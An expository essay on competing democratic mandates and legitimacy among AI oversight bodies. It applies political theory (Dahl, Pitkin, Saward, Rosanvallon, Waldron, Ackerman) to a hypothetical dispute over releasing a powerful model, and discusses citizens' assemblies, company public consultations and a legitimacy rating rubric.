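# Competing democratic mandates and legitimacy among AI oversight bodies

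## What mandates and legitimacy mean when several bodies oversee AI

AI oversight means setting rules for artificial intelligence systems, testing them, permitting or stopping their use, and judging disputes about them. An oversight body is any institution, public or private, that does some of this work. Legislatures, presidents, regulators, testing institutes, courts and company boards all qualify. Most of them say they act on the public's behalf, and these claims can conflict.

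Suppose a company has trained a model that finds weaknesses in software better than any earlier one. The elected president wants it on the market soon and points out that he campaigned on faster AI development. Staff at a public testing institute advise against release because they got past the model's safeguards. Leaders of the legislature answer that the release of such systems should be decided by statute, and that they won an election too. A law that already names who decides would settle the dispute quickly, but without one, each side has a serious argument and no obvious reason to give way.

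The company in this example is a frontier AI developer, one of the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models can also run as AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions towards a goal with limited human direction. An example is a system that compares flights and books a seat, rather than a chatbot that only answers a question about them. Developers do some of the oversight themselves, since they decide what their models will refuse to do. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes this as public authority in practice, held without the usual forms of public authorisation.

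### The right to decide and the belief in that right

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept as binding. It matters most to people who disagree with a decision, because those who agree would go along anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this normative sense from a descriptive one, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate if the people living under it believe it is. The descriptive sense is better called perceived legitimacy, the degree to which people believe a body has the right to decide.

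A body or official can have a legal mandate without public belief in their authority, or the reverse. A testing institute may hold a clear power under statute while most citizens have never heard of it. A popular president may convince the public that he can overrule the institute when the law gives him no such power. Abiri calls this belief "legitimacy", and his main point is that good performance does not produce it. He notes that social media companies gave people far wider access to speech and audiences, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules.

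The public may believe that a body is entitled to its power when it is not. The political theorist David Beetham argued, against Weber, that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, which is a stricter test than whether they approve of it. Suppose that 70 percent of the public trust the testing institute because they assume that AI companies do not fund it. If the companies do fund it, the institute fails the public's own standard even though most people trust it.

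Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that belief in a government's legitimacy leads people to comply with policies that hurt their interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. Without that belief, he argues, a government is either ineffective or on the way to becoming a police state. He adds that the need for justification rises with the stakes, so a policy affecting life, liberty or property needs a stronger argument than one that harms nobody's important interests. By that standard, a decision to release or withhold a model that could help attackers break into hospitals would need a very strong argument.

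Political scientists often trace democratic legitimacy to three sources. Scharpf uses the first two, input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, where the governed can express their preferences and those who govern respond. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve common problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the decision-making process. It depends on whether decision-makers answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see the process, and whether organised citizens get a hearing. Both were writing about the European Union, where unelected bodies such as the central bank hold a good deal of power, so their vocabulary applies fairly well to AI.

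In the hypothetical dispute, the president and the legislature are strongest on input. The institute's best argument is on output, because its staff know more about the model and following their advice should lead to better results. The philosopher Joseph Raz based his account of authority on this idea, holding that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. That helps the institute on whether the safeguards hold, but much less on whether the economic gain is worth the remaining risk, where testers have no special knowledge. None of them starts with an advantage on throughput. The institute gains legitimacy if it publishes its methods and hears the company's objections, and the president loses it if he decides after a private meeting with the company's chief executive.

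Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report a common assumption that good results can make up for low participation as a source of legitimacy, and the reverse. Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, though bad procedure can discredit both. Scharpf is more cautious about whether results and participation can offset each other, and holds that no dimension of legitimacy fully substitutes for another. He also finds that independent agencies in constitutional democracies make real policy choices, but under legislation that fixes their purposes and means, and that a later legislature can reverse their choices or end their independence. So the institute's expertise is a good reason for lawmakers to give it a defined power, but does not place it above them.

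Company bodies have a harder time establishing legitimacy. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. He grants that such a panel can make moderation less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta's power to decide what users may post.

### What an election result can show

A mandate is the authority a body claims to have received from the public, including what that authority covers and when it ends. An institute receives its mandate indirectly, through a statute. Presidents and legislators claim theirs directly from voters, and they usually claim a broader mandate than the evidence supports.

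Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, breaks the presidential version into four steps:

1. The election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It shows that the winner was the first choice of at least a plurality of voters.
3. It shows that a clear majority chose the winner because of his policies and want him to pursue them.
4. When president and Congress disagree over policy, the president's policies should therefore prevail.

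Dahl accepts the first two. The fourth depends on the third, which may be false. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 won by landslides, and large majorities of the voters who cared about the issues supported some of their main policies on them. Yet in the survey analysis that Dahl takes from the political scientist Stanley Kelley, at most 21 percent of respondents named any one of those policies as a reason to like the winner or his party.

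There is a logical problem as well, and better-informed voters would not remove it. A vote is a single choice among bundles of positions. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, retells an example that Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published in 1976. Two parties, Red and Black, take opposite sides on three issues, and each voter picks the party he or she agrees with more often. With the three mixed groups equal in size, the numbers come out like this:

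| Voters | Share | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | Red | Black | Black | Black |
| Group B | 20% | Black | Red | Black | Black |
| Group C | 20% | Black | Black | Red | Black |
| Group D | 40% | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Majority | | Red, 60% | Red, 60% | Red, 60% | Black, 60% |

Black wins the election with 60 percent of the vote, yet on each issue 60 percent of voters disagree with Black. Black can win the same 60 percent with 80 percent of voters opposed on each issue, if groups A, B and C each care about only one issue and agree with Black on that issue alone.

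In *The Price of Majority Support*, Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) show how far a winning platform can depart from majority opinion. In their example of nine voters and seven issues, a party that takes the minority side on all seven wins by five votes to four. They also prove that for *t* yes-or-no issues, there is always a platform that at least half the voters support and that matches majority opinion on (*t* + 1)/2 of them, rounded up. For seven issues that means four, and no higher number can be guaranteed. The model is simple and assumes that issues are independent and that voters weigh them equally. The paradox also cannot occur when the average majority across the issues is three quarters or more. The result therefore shows that a victory alone does not establish support for a particular policy, but not that winners' policies are usually unpopular.

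Surveys might fill the gap. Kelley thought they could recover voters' reasons, and Dahl agrees that a well-grounded mandate claim is possible in principle, but the analysis is laborious and tends to come long after the winners have announced what the election meant. The president in the hypothetical dispute would have an even harder task, because he would have to show that the issue of AI changed how people voted, that those voters preferred his position on it, and that their preference extends to a model that did not exist on election day.

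According to Dahl, an election gives the winner the authority, the right and the opportunity to try to get their policies adopted by constitutional means. Members of Congress receive the same thing. Neither side's reading of the result takes precedence, so the legislature's claim in the AI dispute is no better or worse founded than the president's.

People act on mandate claims regardless of the evidence for them. In *Mandate Politics*, Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2006) found that the media broadly declared only three post-war American elections to be mandates: 1964, 1980 and 1994. Each declaration had a strong but short-lived effect on members of Congress. Dahl found no mandate in either the 1964 or the 1980 election.

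### Separate functions and mutual checks

If no election settles who decides about AI, the answer has to depend more on how the oversight bodies are arranged. Two principles can guide that arrangement, and writers often treat them as one.

Separation of powers gives different functions of government to different bodies with different members. *The Classic Concept*, a study of the American constitution, takes as its benchmark a pure form in which one branch makes law, another executes it, a third judges, and none takes part in the others' work. Checks and balances give each body some power to block, review or undo what another does. The American president's veto and the power of two thirds of each house of Congress to override it are both checks. The framers intended both to depart from pure separation.

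Montesquieu's *The Spirit of Laws* (1748) supported them in this. It argued for dividing power, but also for an executive veto and a legislature able to impeach. James Madison read him as forbidding only that the people who hold the whole power of one branch also exercise the whole power of another. On that reading, branches could have partial control over each other's acts, and Madison thought this control necessary, since "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

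For AI, separation of powers might mean that the legislature sets the conditions for release, an institute tests models against them, and a regulator grants or refuses permission. Separation alone gives each body the final say in its field, so no other body could make the institute correct bad tests. A check would let a court order a second test, or let the legislature suspend a permission while it reviews the results.

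### Monopoly of legitimacy

An actor has a monopoly of legitimacy when it can treat its own mandate as overriding that of every other body. Woodrow Wilson came close to defending such a monopoly in 1908, five years before he became president. Earlier presidents, including Andrew Jackson and James Polk, had claimed to represent the people as directly as Congress did. Wilson went further, arguing that members of Congress spoke for localities and that only the president spoke for the nation. Dahl objects that this view treats the many particular interests that Congress represents as no part of the public good.

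Having the final say on one question is different from having a monopoly, and more common. A court may make the final ruling on whether a permit was lawful without claiming to set AI policy. Bodies other than elected leaders could also claim a monopoly. Testers would be claiming one if they held that their safety findings override any elected decision, and so would a company board that put its own charter above the law.

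The older reason to avoid a monopoly is that whoever holds it may abuse it. Scharpf describes a tradition, from Aristotle through Montesquieu to *The Federalist Papers*, in which self-interested rulers and a tyrannical majority both threaten the common interest. Writers in this tradition guard against both by spreading power among several elected actors, independent courts and agencies, and by putting some rights out of a government's reach. An executive who alone decided which AI models may be released could favour friendly companies or keep the strongest systems for his own use, and nobody else would have standing to object.

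The other reason is that errors can go uncorrected even when nobody has a bad motive. *The Classic Concept* calls the American design "an architecture for learning" and credits this partly to the lack of a fixed hierarchy among the branches. If one body outranks all the others, its mistakes last until it notices them itself. That is a serious defect in AI oversight, where testers can miss a capability and a rule can go out of date within months. But the argument holds only if the bodies can learn different things. If the president, legislature and institute all rely on the developer's own test results, they will all repeat any mistakes in those results.

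The case against dividing authority is also strong. Scharpf writes that adding safeguards adds veto positions, which reduces the capacity to act. He contrasts Britain, where a majority government meets few obstacles, with Germany, where many vetoes have made reform very difficult. Concentrated power is also easier to hold to account, because voters can see who governed. If the model in the AI dispute were released and did harm, the president could blame the institute for unclear advice, the institute could reply that it only advised, and legislators could say that nobody asked them.

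Dividing authority among several bodies can make oversight more or less cautious, depending on what happens when they disagree. Each additional veto makes release harder if a developer needs permission from every body, but it makes stopping a release harder if the developer may proceed unless all the bodies agree to block it.

These objections apply to every check, so a designer should be able to name the abuse or error that a proposed check would catch. They are a weaker argument for giving one body all the oversight power, because one body can make a particular decision quickly and visibly, such as ordering an emergency halt, while others review it afterwards. A harder problem arises when two elected bodies claim the same decision and no principle ranks them, a conflict that the political scientist Juan Linz analysed as dual legitimacy.

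A designer of a new arrangement, or a reviewer of an existing one, can take the work in this order:

1. Test each body's claim to represent the public, including the claims of bodies that nobody elected.
2. Divide the work of oversight, so that no body sets the rules, applies them and judges its own conduct.
3. Set rules for disagreement before one arises.
4. Protect the overseers' independence from those they oversee.
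5. Find out whether the public accepts the resulting arrangement, and on what grounds.

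## Testing each body's claim to represent the public

The president and the legislators in the hypothetical AI dispute can cite an election to support their claim to represent the public, unlike the testing institute, a patients' charity that wants the model withheld, or a developer that says it consulted the public. Election alone is a poor test, since it would disqualify every unelected court and regulator. But a reviewer cannot take each body at its word either, because anyone can claim to speak for the public.

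### Authorisation, accountability, likeness and acting for others

Most modern accounts start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin found that people use the word in several senses, each with its own test:

- **Authorisation:** how did the representative obtain the position?
- **Accountability:** can the people represented punish the representative, or at least get a response?
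- **Likeness:** how closely does the representative resemble them?
- **Acting for:** do the representative's actions serve their interests?

Pitkin also describes symbolic representation, where the test is whether people accept the representative. That is close to perceived legitimacy.

A body can pass one test and fail another. A president who won fairly has authorisation however badly he handles AI, but an American president in his second term cannot stand again, so voters can no longer punish him at an election. A citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question, may resemble the public far more closely than any legislature, but its members never stand for election. Pitkin thought that representation by likeness did not allow for accountability.

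The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as punishment for bad performance from accountability as giving an account of what one did and why. The testing institute can give such an account by publishing its reasons and answering questions, even though voters cannot dismiss its staff. Mansbridge thinks this can be enough when representatives already have their own reasons to do what the public wants and sanctions stay in the background. A public tester with no stake in the result plausibly meets that condition, but a developer that earns money from the release is much less likely to, so its explanations need to be backed by an outside sanction.

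Theorists also disagree about whether representatives should follow instructions, as delegates, or use their own judgement, as trustees. A president who says voters told him to release the model is claiming to be a delegate, but his victory alone does not prove that they gave him that instruction. If he says voters chose him for his judgement, he is claiming to be a trustee and has to defend that judgement.

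### Representative claims

Pitkin's tests work best when a known group has a known representative. The political theorist Michael Saward starts instead from the person claiming to represent a group. He defines a representative claim as a claim to represent a group or to know what represents its interests, which the group may accept or reject. Fossen (2019) sets out the five parts of such a claim in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*.

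Suppose the director of the patients' charity tells a legislative committee that hospital patients want the model withheld. The director is the *maker* of the claim, and the charity is its *subject*, the body that supposedly represents patients. The *object* is the charity's picture of patients as people who care most about protection from cyberattacks. The *referent* is the patients themselves, some of whom may want the model's medical benefits sooner. The committee is one *audience*, and patients who hear about the testimony are another.

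The first thing to check is the gap between object and referent, since the charity has an interest in describing patients as people who agree with it. Fossen adds that Saward conflates two activities that need separate tests, speaking for people and describing them. A lawyer represents her client in court, and in her closing speech she also represents him as an innocent bystander. She can be his lawyer even if he is guilty. Similarly, the charity might have patients' permission to speak for them and still misdescribe what they want, or describe them accurately without that permission.

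Saward offers three kinds of criteria for judging unelected people's claims to represent a group. Connecting criteria concern the claimant's links to institutions that make them look authorised. Confirming criteria concern whether the group accepts the claim, or at least could. Untaintedness criteria concern whether the claimant appears independent of other interests, including those of funders. A charity with 50,000 patient members who vote on its policies would do well on the confirming criteria, but it would do badly on untaintedness if an AI company's competitor paid for its campaign.

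His overall standard is that the right group accepts the claim under reasonable conditions of judgement. Critics have called this approach a normative dead end because acceptance proves little if representatives shape what people want. The political theorist Lisa Disch replies that a reviewer can examine how people came to accept the claim, including who could make rival claims and what chance the group had to answer. For the charity, this means checking whether patients heard from anyone who favoured release.

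Audiences carry some of the responsibility. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that an audience can turn someone into a group's informal representative just by treating them as one, for example by inviting them to testify. She argues that the audience should first establish that the person knows enough and is willing to speak for the group, and that the group has authorised them or would do so. A legislative committee that invites the same three AI charities to every hearing is, perhaps unintentionally, choosing representatives for the public.

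### Impartiality, reflexivity and proximity

Saward's criteria suit advocates better than regulators, who have to decide between advocates. The historian Pierre Rosanvallon has a theory of legitimacy that fits regulators more closely. Rosanvallon (2010), in *Democracy as Impartiality*, argues that electoral legitimacy rests on two fictions: that the majority is the whole people, and that election day stands for the whole term. Other institutions can make up for some of what elections leave out. Ragazzoni (2014), in a review titled *Democratic legitimacy*, distinguishes the three kinds of legitimacy in Rosanvallon's theory:

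- **Impartiality** comes from keeping the same distance from every particular interest, so that no party or group can own the institution.
- **Reflexivity** comes from adding further expressions of the public's will, to correct the bias of any single majority. Constitutional courts are a common example.
- **Proximity** comes from attention to the real situations of individuals.

Rosanvallon's early example of an impartial body is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways. Congress wanted to keep party politics out of railway regulation and doubted that the existing bureaucracy would serve the general interest. Rosanvallon concedes that such commissions are not the public's delegates and do not resemble the public. He thinks they can still represent it in a weaker sense if they consider all relevant information and pay particular attention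 to people who struggle to be heard.

An AI regulator should decide as a group, hear from more than the largest developers, and give reasons that do not depend on who applied. A reviewer can check for each of these. Independence is not enough, because members who cannot be dismissed may still have made up their minds in advance. For example, a regulator whose staff all came from one developer could be free of political pressure but still biased in every case involving that developer.

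Impartiality supports a claim to apply rules fairly but, like the testers' expertise, it does not settle how much risk the public should bear.

### Everyone affected or everyone subject to the rule

Each of these tests assumes that the reviewer knows who the public is. Some theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it (the all-affected principle). Others would give a say only to those the decision binds (the all-subjected principle).

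If the United States permits the release of an AI model that helps attackers break into hospitals, patients in Kenya may suffer, although American law does not bind them. Under the all-subjected principle, the American legislature can still represent everyone who counts, but under the all-affected principle it represents only a small part of the relevant public, because people affected abroad also count.

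The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, comes close to including everyone in the world in every decision. He reasoned that a group cannot know whom a decision will affect until it knows the options and which one it will choose, so it would have to include everyone whom any possible choice might affect. Robert Nozick had earlier objected that being affected does not always give a person a right to a say. In his example, a woman chooses a husband from several suitors. Her choice matters greatly to the men she turns down, but she owes none of them a vote.

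A workable compromise is to give people subject to a rule a share in authorising those who make it, and people affected by it a right to be heard and to challenge it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, lean towards this. They count as public stakeholders everyone outside an AI company who is affected by its products, depends on them or has an interest in them, but do not think every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree. Where the affected group is too large to consult, the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggest representing the main positions in a debate instead of the people who hold them. A hearing on the model could then include someone to argue the case of foreign hospitals, even though the hospitals had not chosen that person.

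### Seven kinds of body compared

The table applies these tests to seven kinds of body in a typical presidential democracy. Details vary by country, so a reviewer should replace each entry with the actual statute, term of office or terms of reference.

| Body | Who authorised it | For what | Until when | Who can revoke it | Sign that the claim is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature | Voters, usually by district | Making law within the constitution | The next election | Voters | It hands over major choices without setting purposes or limits |
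| Elected president | Voters nationally | Carrying out law and using constitutional powers | The end of the term | Voters, if he can stand again; the legislature, by impeachment | He cites his victory as proof of support for a policy few voters considered |
| Appointed regulator | The legislature, by statute | The powers in that statute | The end of members' terms, or repeal | The legislature | It prejudges cases or hears only from companies |
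| Expert evaluator | A minister or a statute | Testing and advice | Whenever the minister or legislature changes its remit | The minister or legislature | It presents a judgement about acceptable risk as a test result |
| Citizens' assembly chosen by lot | The authority that convened it | One question | Delivery of its report | The convening authority | Many invited people decline, or the authority ignores the report without giving reasons |
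| Civil society group | Its members, its donors or nobody | The cause it has chosen | No fixed date | Members and donors, by leaving | The people it claims to speak for reject it, or have no means to |
| Company consultation | The company | The questions the company selects | The day the company closes it | The company | Contentious questions are missing, or the company drops unwelcome answers |

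No body in the table has authority over AI in general. The president and the legislature have the widest mandates, but the constitution limits them and they expire. The institute's narrower mandate may be enough for it to report whether the safeguards held, but it would need a new one to forbid the release.

The fifth column matters most for the last two rows. Patients can publicly reject the charity that speaks for them, but they cannot remove its director. People who took part in a company consultation cannot stop the company from citing their participation, even if it rejected everything they proposed.

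### Assemblies chosen by lot

Citizens' assemblies resemble the public unusually closely, and some theorists want to give them real power for that reason. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that elections favour people with money, connections and confidence, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance to govern. She also argues that a random group contains many ways of thinking about a problem, and that this diversity can improve its decisions more than its members' individual ability can. Members chosen by lot have no campaign to finance or seat to defend, which matters because AI developers have a lot of money to spend on lobbying.

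Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that binding decisions by such assemblies would ask other citizens to defer blindly. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The lottery makes members resemble the public when they arrive.
2. Deliberation then changes their minds, since they hear evidence and arguments that other people have not heard. This is the purpose of the exercise.
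3. By the end, their opinions may differ from those of the public.
4. A citizen who was not there cannot assume that he or she would have reached the same conclusion.
5. If the conclusion binds that citizen anyway, he or she has to obey people over whom he or she has no control.

Suppose 70 percent of the public oppose releasing the hypothetical model, but 70 percent of an assembly support it after four weekends of hearings. The assembly may well be right, but a citizen who still opposes the release has learned only that people like her changed their minds, and some members who shared her view may not have.

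Defenders of assemblies can reply that citizens already defer to legislatures and courts, most of whose reasoning they never follow. Lafont can answer that voters choose legislators partly for their views and can remove them, though in practice this control is weak on a subject as technical as AI. Defenders do better to reply that citizens need not defer blindly if the assembly publishes its evidence, reasons and votes, because they can then look for where they disagree.

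The public can also make the final decision. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia convened an assembly of 160 people, chosen almost entirely by lot, to consider its electoral system. The assembly recommended a new system, and the government put it to a referendum. About 58 percent of voters supported it, short of the 60 percent the government required, so the old system stayed. Such a referendum largely meets Lafont's objection. It is far too slow for deciding whether to release a single model, but could work for a lasting question, such as whether developers need a licence.

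Lafont does not oppose assemblies that advise, start debates or help citizens challenge a decision. Her argument is strong against an assembly that can approve or block a release, but weak against one whose recommendations a legislature must answer in writing.

Most assemblies that have dealt with AI so far have been advisory. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss the EU's approach to AI. Nobody had to adopt their recommendations. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists newer American examples, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. It presents them as evidence that representative AI governance is within reach, but they show little beyond interest in the method, because the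 paper does not report their size, how the organisers selected members, or whether any authority had agreed to act on the results.

Rose, who used to work on governance at Meta, proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. The two are hard to separate in practice. *From Technocracy to Democracy* (Unver, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act leaves much of this implementation to standards bodies. Providers of high-risk systems who follow these bodies' standards are presumed to comply with the law. The standards cover matters such as transparency and human oversight, so the experts who write them also decide how much of each is enough. Unver finds that industry and technical specialists dominate the process, and that civil society groups take part unevenly, often because they lack the resources. An assembly that meets once, before the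 technical work begins, would have no influence over these choices.

### Anthropic's 2023 exercise and other company consultations

Developers have also consulted the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A constitution here is a list of principles that the company uses in training, when a model compares possible answers and learns to prefer those that fit the principles better.

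Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's staff then removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, combined similar ones and rewrote the most widely supported as principles. They trained one small model on this public constitution and another on a constitution the company had written itself.

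The two documents overlapped by roughly half. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. Anthropic reported that the model trained on the public version showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other model on the language and mathematics tests that the company chose.

Anthropic's consultation had a limited claim to represent the public. The sample somewhat resembled American adults, but people in many other countries use Claude. Anthropic authorised the consultation, selected the platform and edited the results. Participants could say which rules the model should follow, but not whether Anthropic should build a more capable one or when to release it. Anthropic had no duty to use what they wrote, and the model it trained on their input was a research model.

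The exercise had a small effect on later products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle, on respect for disability rights, from this research. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution written by its own staff.

Other developers have done something similar. Cohen and Suzor note that Meta piloted citizens' assemblies and that OpenAI funded research on democratic processes for governing AI. Rose writes that Meta's work with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since grown into a forum across several companies. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people worldwide to judge how its models should behave and had changed some of its published rules as a result, though OpenAI itself decided which suggestions to adopt.

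Cohen and Suzor identify two ways such exercises exclude people. The participants may not cover the full range of affected groups, which is hard to avoid when a general-purpose model keeps acquiring new uses. The agenda may also leave out the questions that matter most. They cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial laboratories prefer quick consultations on narrow subjects to involving the public in deciding what problem a product should solve. A company may do this because of deadlines, not to manipulate the outcome, but either way the consultation tends to omit the options that would most disrupt its business.

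Larger samples and better voting software would not solve this. Cohen and Suzor give the example of quadratic voting, which lets people put more votes behind the issues they care about most. It helps a minority with strong feelings but does not restrain a majority that feels strongly too. They argue that people also need ways to contest decisions from outside the consultation, which requires the capacity to organise, a separation of powers and access to information that the company does not control.

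A company consultation may still reveal problems that neither the company nor legislators had noticed, and publishing both constitutions would let outsiders see what changed. The company can fairly say that it asked a sample of people about certain rules and adopted some of their answers, but not that the public approved its model.

### Rating legitimacy and accountability

After applying these tests, a reviewer who wants to compare governance arrangements can use the rubric in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). It rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, two of which bear directly on representation.

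An arrangement is rated strong on legitimacy if it was authorised through a deliberative legislative process and is justified by public reasons that people with different beliefs could accept. It is adequate if those reasons have minor gaps. It is strained if, for example, the criteria for decisions are secret or lawmakers have delegated important choices to undemocratic bodies. It fails if private actors exercise something like government authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected.

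Rost judges accountability by three conditions taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: information about the conduct must be available, somebody must be able to demand a justification, and a competent body must be able to impose consequences. A strong rating requires all three to work, with an independent forum and a record of enforcement. If any of the three conditions is missing altogether, accountability fails.

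Rost applied the rubric to six arrangements and included one of them, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspection of nuclear materials, because people often propose it as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US state courts | Strained | Strained | Trade secrets hide the method from courts and defendants |
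| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Evidence is open to review, and the regulator can order recalls |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | An elected parliament passed it, but standards bodies fill in key terms and many companies assess themselves |
| IAEA nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | States consented by treaty, and inspectors can measure physical material |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | A minister created it without legislation, but it publishes reports and Parliament questions it |
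| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Companies write, apply and interpret their own rules |

The results for the EU and the UK show that legitimacy takes more than authorisation. Rost considers the EU's AI Act the most democratically authorised of the six arrangements, yet rates its legitimacy no higher than that of the British institute, which has no statutory basis.

The British accountability rating is questionable. Rost bases it largely on the institute's own openness and on parliamentary scrutiny. But developers can refuse to give the institute access to a model, and nobody has to tell Parliament when they do. The institute may therefore be reasonably accountable for its own work but unable to hold developers accountable. A reviewer should rate the institute's accountability separately from its power over developers.

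Rost developed the framework and made every rating alone, and he acknowledges that another analyst could reach different conclusions in borderline cases. For example, he accepts that the accountability rating for medical devices could be lowered from strong to adequate, because the regulator depends heavily on manufacturers' own reports once a device is on sale. Six cases are also too few to show causes. The arrangements for the most capable AI systems did worst overall, but they also had the weakest institutions, so the sample cannot show whether the weak institutions or something about these AI systems explains the result.

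He calls having independent raters test the rubric the most important next step. Until then, its main use is to make a reviewer state which condition an arrangement fails and on what evidence. Two people who rate an arrangement separately and then compare notes will at least find out whether they disagree about the facts or about what legitimacy requires.

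## Dividing the work of oversight among bodies

No body that claims to represent the public has a mandate over AI in general, so a designer has to split the work of oversight between several. This is easier if the designer lists the tasks first and then assigns them to bodies. A designer who starts from the powers of existing bodies may miss tasks that none of them covers.

### Six functions of oversight

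Overseeing a model like the one in the hypothetical dispute involves six functions:

1. **Setting rules:** deciding in advance what developers must do, such as showing that a model will not help a beginner break into a hospital's network.
2. **Gathering information:** collecting developers' documents and reports of accidents and misuse.
3. **Testing:** trying to make the model do what the rules forbid.
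4. **Permitting or stopping:** deciding whether the developer may release the model or must withdraw it.
5. **Enforcing:** investigating breaches and punishing them.
6. **Judging disputes:** hearing a developer who thinks a decision was wrong, or an outsider who thinks it was too lenient.

One institute can both gather information and test models, since both tasks need technical staff with access to the model. Setting rules and judging disputes about them are harder to combine well, because a body that wrote a rule will be tempted to interpret it in whatever way supports its own decision. Three writers on the separation of powers help with the less obvious cases. They wrote about government and companies in general, and this section applies their arguments to AI, which they did not discuss.

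### Why a decision should pass through phases

The usual argument for separating powers is that it prevents abuse. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) thinks this argument mostly supports two related but different principles, dispersing power and letting each body check the others. Montesquieu and Madison asserted that combining the functions of government leads to tyranny, but Waldron finds they barely explained why.

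His own explanation is that governments treat people with more respect when they exercise power in stages, which he calls articulated governance. A legislature first makes a general rule. People then have time to learn it and arrange their lives around it. If someone seems to have broken the rule, officials act against that person only after a court has heard both sides.

Waldron illustrates this with the story of Voltaire. A nobleman's servants beat him up, and when he complained, he was imprisoned in the Bastille. Waldron argues that even if Voltaire had deserved a beating, we would want a statute that had threatened that penalty long before, a hearing where he could face his accusers, and a formal decision on how to carry out the sentence. These stages give Voltaire and others several chances to intervene, though they do not necessarily reduce what the government can do.

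This applies equally to leaders with a democratic mandate. Even if the president in the AI dispute won a fair election after promising faster AI development, he would still have to turn that promise into a general rule and let others apply it to the model. The legislature has to respect the stages too. Madison complained that American state legislatures in the 1780s passed measures against particular people, closing their businesses or taking their estates. A statute banning one named company's model would have the same fault, because legislators would not have had to decide which models in general are too dangerous to release.

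Waldron adds that each function has its own integrity, which considerations from another function can contaminate. His examples include the Soviet practice of "telephone justice", in which a powerful politician phoned the judge. A minister who phones a tester to say how much the economy needs a certain model is doing something similar.

The legislature can prepare for emergencies by passing a general rule on halts beforehand, naming who may order one and how soon a court must hear the developer. Without such a rule, divided oversight could be too slow. If attackers are already using a model against hospitals, nobody can wait for a new statute and a full hearing. Waldron cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who doubt that the separation of powers can cope with the demands of modern government. With the rule in place, the developer knows the procedure in advance and still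 gets a hearing, although the hearing comes after the halt, which departs from Waldron's order.

### A branch for regulation and a branch for integrity

Waldron works with the three traditional branches. In *The New Separation of Powers*, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman (2000) thinks three are too few for a modern state. The American federal government had 2,597 non-military officials in 1802 and about 1.87 million in 1997, and the framers of the constitution had not planned for a government that large.

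Ackerman proposes a regulatory branch because he thinks regulators do make law and should. Legislatures have neither the time nor the expertise to keep up with changing scientific evidence. When they have tried to settle technical details of environmental policy themselves, the results were sometimes badly counterproductive. Ackerman wants constitutions to drop the fiction that officials only fill in the details of what the legislature has already decided. In return for the power to make rules, regulators would have to let the public take part, show that they have the expertise they claim, and accept judicial review.

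Ackerman's other proposal is an integrity branch, which would watch the rest of government for corruption. He would give its members very high salaries that the legislature could not cut, careers that never place them under people they might investigate, and a guaranteed share of government revenue. He sees that the branch could become a political weapon, and leaves open whether it should be able to investigate the most senior elected officials. Hong Kong and Singapore both reduced corruption with special agencies, but Ackerman warns against drawing too much from them because both were autocracies at the time and the agencies answered to the ruler.

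In AI oversight, a regulatory branch would decide matters such as how long outside testers must have with a model before its release. An integrity branch would investigate whether an official wrote a lenient version of that rule while negotiating a job with a developer.

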